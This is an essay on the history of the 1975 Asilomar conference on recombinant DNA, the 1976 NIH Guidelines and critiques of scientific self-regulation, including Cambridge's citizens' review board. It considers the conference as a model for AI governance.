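# Asilomar as a template for AI, from the 2017 AI Principles to the 2025 anniversary summit

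## The 1975 conference on recombinant DNA and the rules it produced

The Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 in Pacific Grove, California. Molecular biologists met to decide whether to resume certain genetic experiments that they had voluntarily stopped the year before, and with what safeguards. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with suitable barriers to keep the organisms from escaping. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) replaced their recommendations with detailed rules that were binding on the laboratories it funded.

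AI researchers have since treated the meeting as a precedent for their own field, and a panel of them drew on it in 2009. In January 2017 the non-profit Future of Life Institute convened the conference that produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, and a further set of principles followed in 2026. They borrowed the "Asilomar model", in which experts in a field identify a risk, meet by invitation, agree on a statement and propose rules for their own work. Any comparison with AI depends on what the biologists did, most of which was technical.

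### Recombinant DNA and the SV40 experiment

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and a living cell can then copy it. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, described a typical experiment. The researcher starts with a vector, a small DNA molecule that replicates independently of the cell's chromosome. The vector may be a virus or a plasmid, a ring of extra DNA found in bacteria. A restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA, opens the vector and cuts up "foreign" DNA from another species. The cut pieces have sticky ends that pair with one another, and a second enzyme seals the joins. The researcher then puts the combined molecule into a host cell, usually the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies.

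The plan that set off the controversy came from the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the 1976 rules, reconstructed the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) from interviews, archives and the conference's tape recordings. By his account, Berg wanted to find out whether simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus, could carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. According to Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the laboratory, instead proposed putting the virus's genes into *E. coli*, where a plasmid would make many copies of them.

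In June 1971 Mertz described the idea at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and made human cells in culture look like tumour cells. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so Pollack feared that a bacterium with tumour-virus genes might escape the laboratory, settle in people and spread. The evidence that SV40 harmed humans was thin even then. Several million people had received early polio vaccine containing the virus, and what was known about them did not suggest any change in their cancer rates.

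Berg at first thought the objection outrageous. He then discussed it with colleagues and friends. Nobody had hard data, and he could not persuade himself that the risk was zero. He later said on television that he had also doubted he had the right to accept the risk on behalf of the people who worked around him. Late in 1971 he postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, though his group went on to join SV40 and bacterial DNA in the test tube.

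Other laboratories could not easily have repeated the work, because the early method needed six enzymes. That changed in 1972, when Mertz found that a newly isolated enzyme, EcoRI, leaves sticky ends wherever it cuts. Within months, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had used it to join two antibiotic-resistance plasmids and put the result into *E. coli*. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Berg as saying that the new technique "made it possible for anybody to do anything."

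### From the Gordon Conference to the moratorium

Berg had already organised one meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, where about 100 scientists discussed the hazards of tumour viruses. Its published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA. Open discussion of the subject began that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a yearly gathering of specialists in New Hampshire, after Boyer told the audience what EcoRI could do. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time for a discussion of hazards. They got about half an hour on the last morning. Those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science, to set up a committee, and agreed to publish the request.

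In their letter, dated 17 July 1973, Singer and Söll explained that biologists could now join DNA from different sources, such as animal viruses and bacteria, and might create hybrid plasmids or viruses with unpredictable biological activity. They said such work might advance knowledge and relieve disease, but some hybrids might endanger laboratory workers and the public. The Academy's president passed the matter on, and Berg took charge of the committee at Singer's suggestion.

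By this time scientists were writing to Berg and Cohen for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. On 17 April 1974, Berg met with six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they decided that day to take the unusual step of asking scientists everywhere to stop.

Their letter came out in *Science* on 26 July 1974 over eleven signatures, among them those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked for a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on two types of experiment:

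- **Type 1** covered new self-replicating plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, where those strains had neither before. It also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
- **Type 2** covered the joining of DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to self-replicating DNA such as bacterial plasmids or other viral DNA. Berg's abandoned experiment belonged here.

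The moratorium did not cover a third kind of work, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial vectors. The signers asked only that colleagues weigh such plans carefully, because many animal cells share sequences with tumour viruses. They also asked the NIH director to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975.

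They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that a pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research. They set no end date for the pause, which was to last until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and the outstanding questions were at least partly resolved. They had no power to enforce it, though the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed.

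### Four days at Asilomar

The organising committee consisted of Berg, David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer. Attendance was by invitation only. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists three grounds for an invitation: being chosen by the chairs of the scientific sessions, doing or contemplating recombinant DNA work, or having special knowledge of how to assess and handle the hazards. The committee did not seek official representatives of governments or scientific agencies. Fredrickson adds that Berg took suggestions but drew up the final list himself.

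Accounts differ on how many people attended. The organisers counted 155 participants: 83 from US institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. A few of the 134 non-press participants were lawyers or officials. Fredrickson writes of about 150 molecular biologists and 16 reporters, while Distillations gives a figure of more than 140 scientists from 16 countries. The organisers' count deserves the most weight because they compiled it at the time and attached a list of names. Reporters could attend the whole meeting on condition that they filed nothing until it ended.

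The programme had five subject areas: the ecology of plasmids and gut bacteria, the use of bacterial plasmids for cloning, recombinants with animal virus DNA, recombinants with DNA from higher organisms, and the ethical and legal concerns the work raised. The organisers did not include biological weapons or genetic intervention in human beings as subject areas, and the meeting's statement has no recommendation on either. Fears of biological warfare and hopes for gene therapy still came up in conversation, according to Distillations.

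Baltimore opened the first morning by telling the participants that they had to decide which experiments to do and what precautions to take beforehand. He warned that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. Specialists spent much of the time that followed presenting their own research to one another. Three working groups had to bring draft recommendations.

The plasmid group presented a long, strict scheme for classifying experiments on Tuesday. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, worried that such recommendations would harden into legislation. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked for a show of hands from panel members who had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics, and the members conceded that they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium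 to end without the panel's proposed restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

That afternoon Brenner turned the discussion from physical containment, the laboratory barriers that keep an organism in, to biological containment. He led a session on using bacteria, plasmids and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Safer organisms would let more experiments go ahead, and several scientists sat up that night to design a disabled version of lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. The working group on animal viruses was more relaxed than the plasmid group and would have let most experiments proceed under existing cancer-research guidelines. One member, Andrew Lewis of NIH, dissented and wanted the experiments to wait for safer vectors. A day later the group endorsed both physical and biological containment.

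On Wednesday participants received an open letter in which Science for the People, an activist organisation of scientists, objected to any decision made without public participation. The conference did not formally discuss it. The third working group then reported on DNA from higher organisms. The experiments its members thought potentially hazardous were also the ones most likely to show whether the hazard was real.

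The lawyers spoke that evening. Harold Green had told the meeting on Monday that government would ultimately determine the policy. Alexander Capron, of the University of Pennsylvania, now told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that public bodies would insist on a say. "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments," he said, as Distillations quotes him, because both risk and benefit called for a social decision. Roger Dworkin, of Indiana University, discussed what might happen to the scientists themselves after an accident. He explained negligence, which is liability for carelessness, and strict liability, which can apply without carelessness, as well as when the law treats an act as the cause of an injury. He also covered workers' compensation and the federal agency for workplace safety, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor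 might have the last word on recombinant DNA. The scientists found this more alarming than anything else the lawyers said. Fredrickson believes that the evening made them more determined to finish the job themselves, and the organisers stayed up most of the night working on a draft.

Every participant had a copy of that draft on Thursday morning, with a deadline of noon. Berg hoped to reach agreement informally, but Brenner asked participants whether they agreed that the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority raised their hands. Debate on the later parts was more contentious, with amendments from the floor and more shows of hands. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole text as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against it, including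 Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky later said they had too.

The organisers redrafted the text after the participants approved it, to reflect the votes and later written comments, so the published wording differs. They also dropped a section that the participants had never discussed, because it mainly concerned American institutions, and put an outline for monitoring compliance in an appendix to their own report. The Academy's Assembly of Life Sciences approved the summary statement on 20 May 1975, and it appeared in June.

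### How the statement matched containment to risk

In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) began from the principles that containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they proposed that standards begin high and be tightened or relaxed as knowledge improved. They defined four levels of containment.

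| Level | Estimated risk | Main physical measures | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Ordinary clinical laboratory practice: coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | A new kind of organism, but no sign that the added DNA will appreciably change its ecology, make it much more harmful or block treatment | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Existing vectors, with safer ones as they become available |
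| Moderate | A probability of creating an agent with significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, cabinets for transfers, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Appreciably impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

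The containment level depended largely on the source of the DNA. Experiments with bacteria that exchange genes in nature required only minimal containment, because they were unlikely to create anything new. Combining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes required at least low containment. DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, required moderate containment because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

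Berg and colleagues assigned no containment level to some experiments, which they wanted scientists to defer. These were the cloning of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, the cloning of toxin genes, and any culture of more than 10 litres whose recombinant DNA could make products harmful to people, animals or plants. Unlike the 1974 moratorium, the new rules allowed work with animal virus DNA at the moderate level and some antibiotic-resistance experiments at the moderate or high level. They kept toxin genes off limits, as the moratorium had.

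### The NIH Guidelines of 1976

The new NIH advisory committee on recombinant DNA met on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Its members then debated three versions of the permanent rules. A second committee, which advised the NIH director and had extra consultants in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, considered whether the proposals balanced public safety against the knowledge researchers hoped to gain. Fredrickson issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) stated that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions than the Guidelines did.

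The Guidelines split containment into two scales, physical and biological. Physical containment ran from P1, standard microbiological practice, to P4, an isolated maximum-security facility. Biological containment for *E. coli* had three grades, starting with EK1, the ordinary laboratory strain K-12 with existing vectors. For EK2, laboratory tests had to show that a weakened combination of host and vector almost never survived outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required confirming the same result in animals, including humans or other primates. Every permitted experiment received both a P level and an EK level, so that one barrier could make up for a failure of the other.

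The experiment that Berg had put off, joining SV40 DNA to a plasmid and growing it in *E. coli*, shows how the 1975 statement worked. Because the DNA came from an animal virus, the statement classed the work as moderate risk. The researcher therefore needed a limited-access laboratory at negative pressure, with cabinets, gloves and filtered vacuum lines, and a host and vector with demonstrably restricted growth outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected such organisms "in the near future", so in March 1975 even a fully equipped laboratory would have had to wait for them. The rules were less strict for pieces of the virus that a researcher had purified and shown to be unable to turn cells cancerous. Researchers could put those into existing vectors at the moderate level, and could use a low-risk laboratory once safer vectors arrived.

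Under the 1976 Guidelines, the researcher first checked the list of forbidden experiments. It included DNA from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute classed as moderate risk, but the institute classed SV40 as low risk, so the experiment could proceed. Singer's summary gives two options for animal virus DNA in *E. coli*, P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so P4 with EK2 was the only option available, and few laboratories had P4 facilities. Once the researcher had cloned the DNA and shown it to be free of harmful regions, the requirement fell to P3 with EK2. The moderate-risk laboratory of 1975 resembles P3, so the same experiment now needed either a more secure building or a more thoroughly tested bacterium.

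The list of prohibitions had also grown to include the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA, changes likely to make plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species, and the transfer of drug resistance to microbes not known to acquire it naturally, where that could undermine treatment.

NIH enforced the rules through research grants. The scientist in charge of a project had to estimate its hazards in the application, certify that the necessary facilities and training existed, and report accidents and serious illness. Each institution had to set up a biohazard committee to inspect equipment and facilities. NIH reviewers checked the hazard estimate as part of the ordinary scientific review, and disputes they could not settle went to the advisory committee or an NIH office.

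At first the Guidelines bound only NIH's own laboratories, its grantees and its contractors. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had applied them to their grantees, and an interagency committee later secured the agreement of the remaining agencies concerned. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the Guidelines were not law. Agencies could enforce them only against researchers who took federal money, though Singer anticipated extensive voluntary compliance in privately funded work. NIH did not substantially relax the restrictions until the end of 1978.

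## Historians' objections to Asilomar as a model of self-rule

People who invoke the 1975 conference remember it in three incompatible ways, according to Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University who helped to organise the fiftieth-anniversary summit in February 2025. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) summarises his welcoming address. Some remember scientists governing themselves responsibly. Others remember scientists harming themselves by needlessly casting doubt on their own work and disrupting it. Still others remember an elite that excluded outsiders and served its own interests by escaping regulation.

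Admirers and critics of Asilomar often conflate three claims: that the safeguards suited the hazards, that the people who met there were entitled to decide for everyone their decision affected, and that experts in another field could copy the procedure and expect a similar result. A good safety record can support the first claim, but it does not show that the right people wrote the rules, or that the same kind of meeting would work for a technology with different hazards and different employers.

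### The standard account and its use in AI policy

In the standard account, scientists foresaw a danger, paused, wrote sound rules and earned the public's trust. Berg told the story this way in a 2008 *Nature* essay. He stressed that scientists, not politicians, religious groups or journalists, had raised the alarm, and wrote that they had done so while the risks were still unclear.

The case for Asilomar as a model of self-rule is strong. The scientists who stopped their experiments had the most to gain from continuing, no law required them to stop, and nobody had yet been harmed. They resumed work within months under safeguards that other people could inspect. Berg thought the meeting had opened "an exceptional era for science" and for public discussion of science policy. Berg and Singer (1995) had already said almost the same thing in *The recombinant DNA controversy*.

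Writers on AI policy still repeat the account, though they draw different lessons from it. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) presents the conference as scientific self-regulation, in which researchers make and enforce the rules for their own work. It credits the scientists with the first "rulebook" for genetic engineering and uses the case to support measured rules informed by industry. Abiri (2025) wants stronger regulation of AI, and in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the moratorium and the tiers of containment to show that risky research can continue under careful controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the bans on cloning toxin genes and DNA from dangerous pathogens as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on their own research. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind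 (2026) cite the 1975 conference as a precedent for self-regulation in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*.

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference had not sought government representatives, and few lawyers or officials attended. Some later accounts make the meeting sound more inclusive than it was. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, for example, says the scientists worked with government observers and ethicists.

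Abiri's evidence that the controls worked is Berg's statement, in his essay, that researchers around the world had carried out countless recombinant DNA experiments in the 33 years since the conference without a reported incident. The record would look the same whether containment had held back dangerous organisms or the organisms had never been dangerous, so it doesn't establish that the controls worked. In the latter case the rules prevented nothing, though they were still a reasonable precaution in 1975, when nobody had data.

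Some scientists remember the episode as self-harm. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes his campaign from 1975 onwards against any legislation on recombinant DNA research. In 1981 he and John Tooze published *The DNA Story*, a 600-page collection of letters, reports and cartoons, which they presented as a drama that began with calls for a moratorium and ended in a worldwide boom industry. They claimed to be as impartial as possible, but the selection clearly reflected their own opinions. Watson's complaint also depends on hindsight. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and in July 1974 no one could have shown that it was unnecessary.

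### An agenda limited to laboratory safety

Charles Weiner, a historian of science, and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist at Tufts University, objected that the organisers had limited the conference to the question molecular biologists were best equipped to answer, which was how to stop organisms from escaping. Genetic engineering also raised questions about altering human beings, about weapons and about who would control the technique. An agreement on containment could not settle those questions, even if its rules were sound.

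Weiner described the focus at Asilomar as "on the means, not the ends." Stevens and Newman (2025) quote the remark in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, an essay against the biotechnology industry, and add that scientists had often discussed human genetic engineering at professional meetings between the war and the early 1970s. The organisers therefore knew about the subject when they left it off the programme.

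Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend the Asilomar meeting. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, argues that Meselson would have given the participants a better understanding of the threat from such weapons, and counts his absence among the reasons to doubt how representative the meeting was.

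Events after 1975 strengthen the objection. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut (2015), in *CRISPR Democracy*, point out that the participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. When US regulators later approved genetically modified crops with little public notice, activists had to sue to make the regulators follow existing law, such as the requirement for an environmental impact statement. Abroad, opponents destroyed research plots, consumers boycotted products, governments restricted imports, and the dispute reached the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff and colleagues interpret these events as citizens around the world reopening questions that the scientists had excluded.

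These historians overstate one part of the case. They write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale was not discussed, but the 1975 statement deferred some cultures of more than 10 litres. The NIH, a public body, filled the gap on deliberate release within sixteen months by prohibiting it in its 1976 Guidelines. Neither measure dealt with patents, farmers' livelihoods or food supplies, which became just as contentious.

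Defenders reply that the meeting succeeded because its agenda was narrow. An organiser of its twenty-fifth-anniversary reunion reported a consensus on this point in an essay excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). This is plausible, since the participants barely agreed on containment in four days and would probably not have agreed on human genetic engineering as well. But the same essay concludes that a group dominated by scientists is too self-interested and unrepresentative to take on the wider issues that gene editing raises. If the procedure depends on a narrow agenda, it suits only technologies whose main problems are narrow.

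### Keeping the law at a distance

Scientists might have left topics out for practical reasons, but Susan Wright, who wrote a history of the controversy, saw a political purpose in how they handled it. She argued that they wanted to keep control of their research and avert legislation. By this argument, they expected outsiders to write stricter rules than their own, and voluntary rules would weaken the case for a law.

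Some of the best evidence comes from the organisers. In 1974 David Baltimore told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the coming conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he was sure would constrict researchers too much. Stevens and Newman, who quote him, also report that he admitted scientists were caught between their own interest and the public's. *Trust in Science* (2017), a paper on gene editing, quotes Berg on the fear that public debate "would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology." It treats the scientists' measures as partly an attempt to build trust in response to that fear.

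Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Jasanoff and colleagues say that the threat of legislation led scientists to add a handful of public-interest representatives to the NIH advisory committee on recombinant DNA, but doubt that these members had much influence on policy.

Baltimore helped to organise the conference and was speaking before it took place, so his remark establishes a motive, but it does not show that the rules were weak. A scientist who wants to head off a law has a reason to write rules strict enough to satisfy legislators. NIH then made the conference's rules stricter and tied them to its grants. The scientists ended up heavily regulated, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they escaped regulation.

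The objection is stronger when it concerns who controlled oversight. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, notes that most members of the NIH committee were professional biomedical researchers and that oversight stayed within the scientific community. The Guidelines also did not bind private companies, and Wright described Congress's failure to regulate private work as a "non-decision". Scientists avoided a statute and, with it, a regulator independent of the agency that funded them.

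In *Self-Regulation of Science* (2016), Baskin, Gatter and colleagues study the first version of the NIH Guidelines and conclude that scientists regulated themselves successfully for four decades. They credit the researchers' willingness to pause exciting experiments, their concern for public health, and their openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. This is a fair answer to the charge that the scientists were merely cynical, but "self-regulation" is an odd name for rules that a government agency issued and enforced. *The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing* (2017) makes a more modest claim, that self-regulation together with public deliberation can lead to regulation. On that view, a meeting of scientists is a legitimate first step if others can change its decisions.

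### Who decides what the public should worry about

J. Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University and Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard object to the authority scientists claimed as well as the rules they wrote. In *CRISPR Democracy*, they and Saha argue that when scientists define a risk in the terms they know best, everyone else must defer to them about what is at stake. Scientists tend to treat other concerns from the public as ignorance. Yet the three write that studies of technical controversies have repeatedly found that opponents often understand the technology but have different ideas about how to live with it. Society therefore loses the chance to decide which forms of progress it wants, or to refuse one.

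They support this reading with a phrase from Berg's *Nature* essay, which credits the conference with allowing geneticists to "push research to its limits" without endangering public health. They infer that scientists believed they had a right to go as far as they could unless someone identified a technical danger. The phrase is poor evidence for what Berg believed, because it appears in the summary above the essay, which refers to him in the third person and was probably written by an editor. The moratorium letter and the 1975 statement are better evidence. Both present hazard as the reason for restraint, and neither allows for a society that judges an experiment safe but does not want it done.

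In *Taking responsibility*, an essay in *Science* for the fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argued that Asilomar's legacy lies in its approach to self-regulation rather than in any specific rule. He argued that this approach may have won public acquiescence and protected scientists' autonomy for a time, but in the long run it "engendered reactive distrust."

If he is right, the standard account has the effect on public trust backwards. Jasanoff and colleagues give some reasons to think so. Trust took years or decades to build, and scientists had to keep adding layers of oversight to win it. When Watson became the first director of the Human Genome Project, he set aside money for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. He explained that delay might have been used as false evidence that he was a "closet eugenicist". Later, the National Academies recommended committees to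 supervise work on human embryonic stem cells, beyond anything Congress had asked for.

These cases show that self-regulation did not create lasting trust, but not that it caused the distrust. People had independent reasons to worry about embryos or eugenics, and the arguments over modified crops were also about patents, trade and the power of large companies. Supporting Hurlbut's claim would require a comparison with a place where the public had a say from the start.

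In a January 2025 editorial for *Science*, which the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises, Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan focused on the people missing from Asilomar. She argued that the conference reinforced the ideas that only people with the relevant scientific expertise should guide the rules and that physical risk should be the main concern. Countries in the Global South later saw the issues differently. Civil society groups consulted local farmers, and some governments contested the patents on modified crops or imposed moratoria and bans. Western scientists dismissed the experience behind those decisions. Parthasarathy saw this as a missed opportunity to connect technology with politics, economics and culture, and probably to earn more trust in the West as well.

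The composition of the meeting supports her argument. Jasanoff and colleagues write that Americans dominated, Europeans were a minority and nobody came from the developing world. It is impossible to know whether a broader group would have foreseen the fight over crops. In 1971 it took a specialist such as Robert Pollack to see any danger in Berg's experiment, so experts will often have to speak first about a new technique, but that does not mean they should also make the final decision about it.

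### Patents and company scientists

Critics also object that some of the people writing the rules stood to profit from the research. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer applied for a patent on their recombinant DNA technique in 1974, the same year they both signed the letter asking for the moratorium. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) judges that a cloning experiment they had done with Berg's graduate student John Morrow helped to change how both scientists and the public felt about the technique. According to Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, the Asilomar participants included representatives of various companies. Researchers could already imagine using modified bacteria to make insulin.

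This establishes a conflict of interest, but it need not mean that money decided how people voted. Cohen even voted against the final statement, on procedural grounds. Krimsky observed that scientists typically do not feel susceptible to influences that everyone recognises in public officials, a more useful point than an accusation of greed. A panel with no lay members would have had nobody to point this out.

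Berg himself saw commercial research as a limit on the model. In the 2008 essay he argued that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it is too late once corporate scientists dominate the research. There are practical reasons to agree. NIH's power to withhold grants gave it no leverage over companies, and a company that paused its work risked losing ground to a rival.

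The opportunity in genetic engineering was brief by his own test. Scheffler estimates that commercial applications soon accounted for 95 per cent or more of all use of recombinant DNA. The condition also matters when applying the model to AI, where companies do much of the leading research.

### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked people outside the profession to decide, which the Asilomar organisers had not done. Ann Arbor, Michigan, had taken up the issue earlier, but Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, attracted far more attention. Scheffler, a historian at MIT, reconstructed the episode from hearings, city records and company documents.

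Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, one level below maximum containment. In February 1976 it announced a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper. The notice described renovating space for work on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" and did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe the university's review. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story on biohazards at Harvard. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, saw it and called hearings.

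Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, but his questions were good. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in a maximum-security laboratory in an unpopulated area than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, and the dean said he would sympathise with the mayor. He asked where the waste would go, because the city's sewers overflowed into the river. Vellucci treated the risk as a matter of public health for the people living nearby, whereas the Asilomar statement had dealt with risk inside the laboratory.

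One protester at the hearing held a sign that read "No recombination without representation!" Campos starts from that slogan in "Recombining Representation", his 2026 essay in *Science*. According to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, he argues that the conflict was about who has standing to shape a powerful technology, and that the lasting result was the citizens' board that followed the spectacle.

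The city council imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, then created the Cambridge Experimental Review Board. Its members included Krimsky, clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and leaders of neighbourhood organisations. The board worked as a kind of citizens' court and demanded proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt."

In January 1977, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board recommended letting the research go ahead, with more restrictions than NIH required and health monitoring for laboratory workers. The city council turned the recommendations into an ordinance that prohibited P4 experiments and required all others to comply strictly with the NIH Guidelines. A new city committee supervised the universities' biohazard committees.

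The outcome is evidence against the fear that public involvement would cripple the science, because people without specialist training studied a technical dispute for months and reached a moderate decision. It also supports the claim that the NIH rules were technically sound, because a sceptical board with no stake in the research adopted them as its starting point.

But Cambridge's rules made research harder. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade experiments he wanted to do, even though NIH allowed them. Until Harvard finished its laboratory, its biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York or farther away. The city's health commissioner was unmoved. He thought that if researchers lacked organisms safe enough for their experiments, they had a motive to create them.

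The board also complicates the complaint about a narrow agenda, because its lay members narrowed theirs too. They decided that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were beyond their remit and considered only health, much as the scientists had done. They had little choice, since the city's authority came from its power to protect public health. But in Cambridge an elected council set the limits and could change them, which gave the procedure a legitimacy that an invitation from Berg could not.

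### Congress and the relaxation of the rules

At the national level, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned the federal health secretary in November 1976 over the regulation of recombinant DNA. Members of Congress drafted bills to govern the research and debated them at length, but none became law. Opponents also went to court to try to stop the research.

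Scientists could see the failure of the bills as a vindication, and Wright saw it as the purpose of the exercise, but the failure alone doesn't show which reading is right. A legislature may drop a bill because the danger turned out to be small, because a powerful group lobbied against it, or because members disagree about details. Jasanoff and colleagues similarly deny that the absence of a national law is a good measure of trust in science.

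Weiner connected the relaxation of the NIH rules with the deregulatory, pro-business policies of the Reagan administration. Those policies may well explain how far the relaxation went, but they cannot explain how it began, because NIH first substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978, two years before Reagan's election. The Asilomar statement had also provided for looser rules if researchers found less danger, so relaxing them for that reason followed the original plan.

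The critics' stronger objection is that scientists mostly judged the evidence among themselves. In early 1981 the founders of the company Genetics Institute told the neighbouring city of Somerville that the early fears had been illusory and the work of political extremists. One of them offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to a meeting and were not persuaded. An alderman reminded the scientists that people with their training had found the technique frightening only five years earlier, and asked how they expected Somerville to feel. Experts had changed their minds over years of meetings and experiments in which the residents had taken no part.

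### Local rules and the biotechnology industry

Scheffler's main finding is that local regulation continued as federal rules loosened. Towns around Boston kept adopting their own rules, and ninety communities in the region had done so by 2024. Companies came to support these rules, though most accounts of the period suggest otherwise.

Biogen, whose founders included scientists from Harvard and MIT, was the first biotechnology company to settle in Cambridge. When it looked for a site in 1980, one investor warned that the city's biohazard committee would limit its work. Company documents show that it chose Cambridge anyway, partly because its scientific advisers insisted on being close to the two universities. Its finance chief acknowledged that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places, but wrote that the battle there "has been fought", while the surrounding towns were unpredictable.

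By then the city had accidentally repealed its own ordinance, and Biogen helped revive it. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and agreed to sterilise its waste. It resisted an annual review of its permit, which could have closed an expensive plant at any time, and agreed to a yearly inspection instead. The council passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

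The Genetics Institute learned the same lesson by trying to avoid Cambridge. It gave up on Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules and seemed ready to ban the work. It then chose a site in Boston, where residents of the Mission Hill neighbourhood were already fighting a hospital power plant and organised against the laboratory too. Boston adopted rules much like Cambridge's, and in 1982 the company moved to Cambridge. Vellucci told its chief executive in private that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company and its taxes and jobs in the city.

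Banks and landlords gave firms a further reason to want settled rules. Laboratories could cost four times as much as ordinary offices and were hard to convert, so lenders worried that local opposition might delay or close them. Some asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had gone through the approval process. From the early 1990s the industry's association offered towns a model ordinance based largely on Cambridge's, and in 2009 it began to rate communities from bronze to platinum by how ready they were for biotechnology.

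Rice University's account of Campos's essay says the Cambridge policies helped make the city a global biotechnology capital. Scheffler's evidence supports the more cautious conclusion that strict rules did not drive the industry away and that predictable rules had commercial value. But Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT in any case, and companies in California often chose towns with lenient rules or none. When Emeryville adopted its own rules, the firm Cetus, which already had laboratories there, stayed in the hope that nobody would enforce them.

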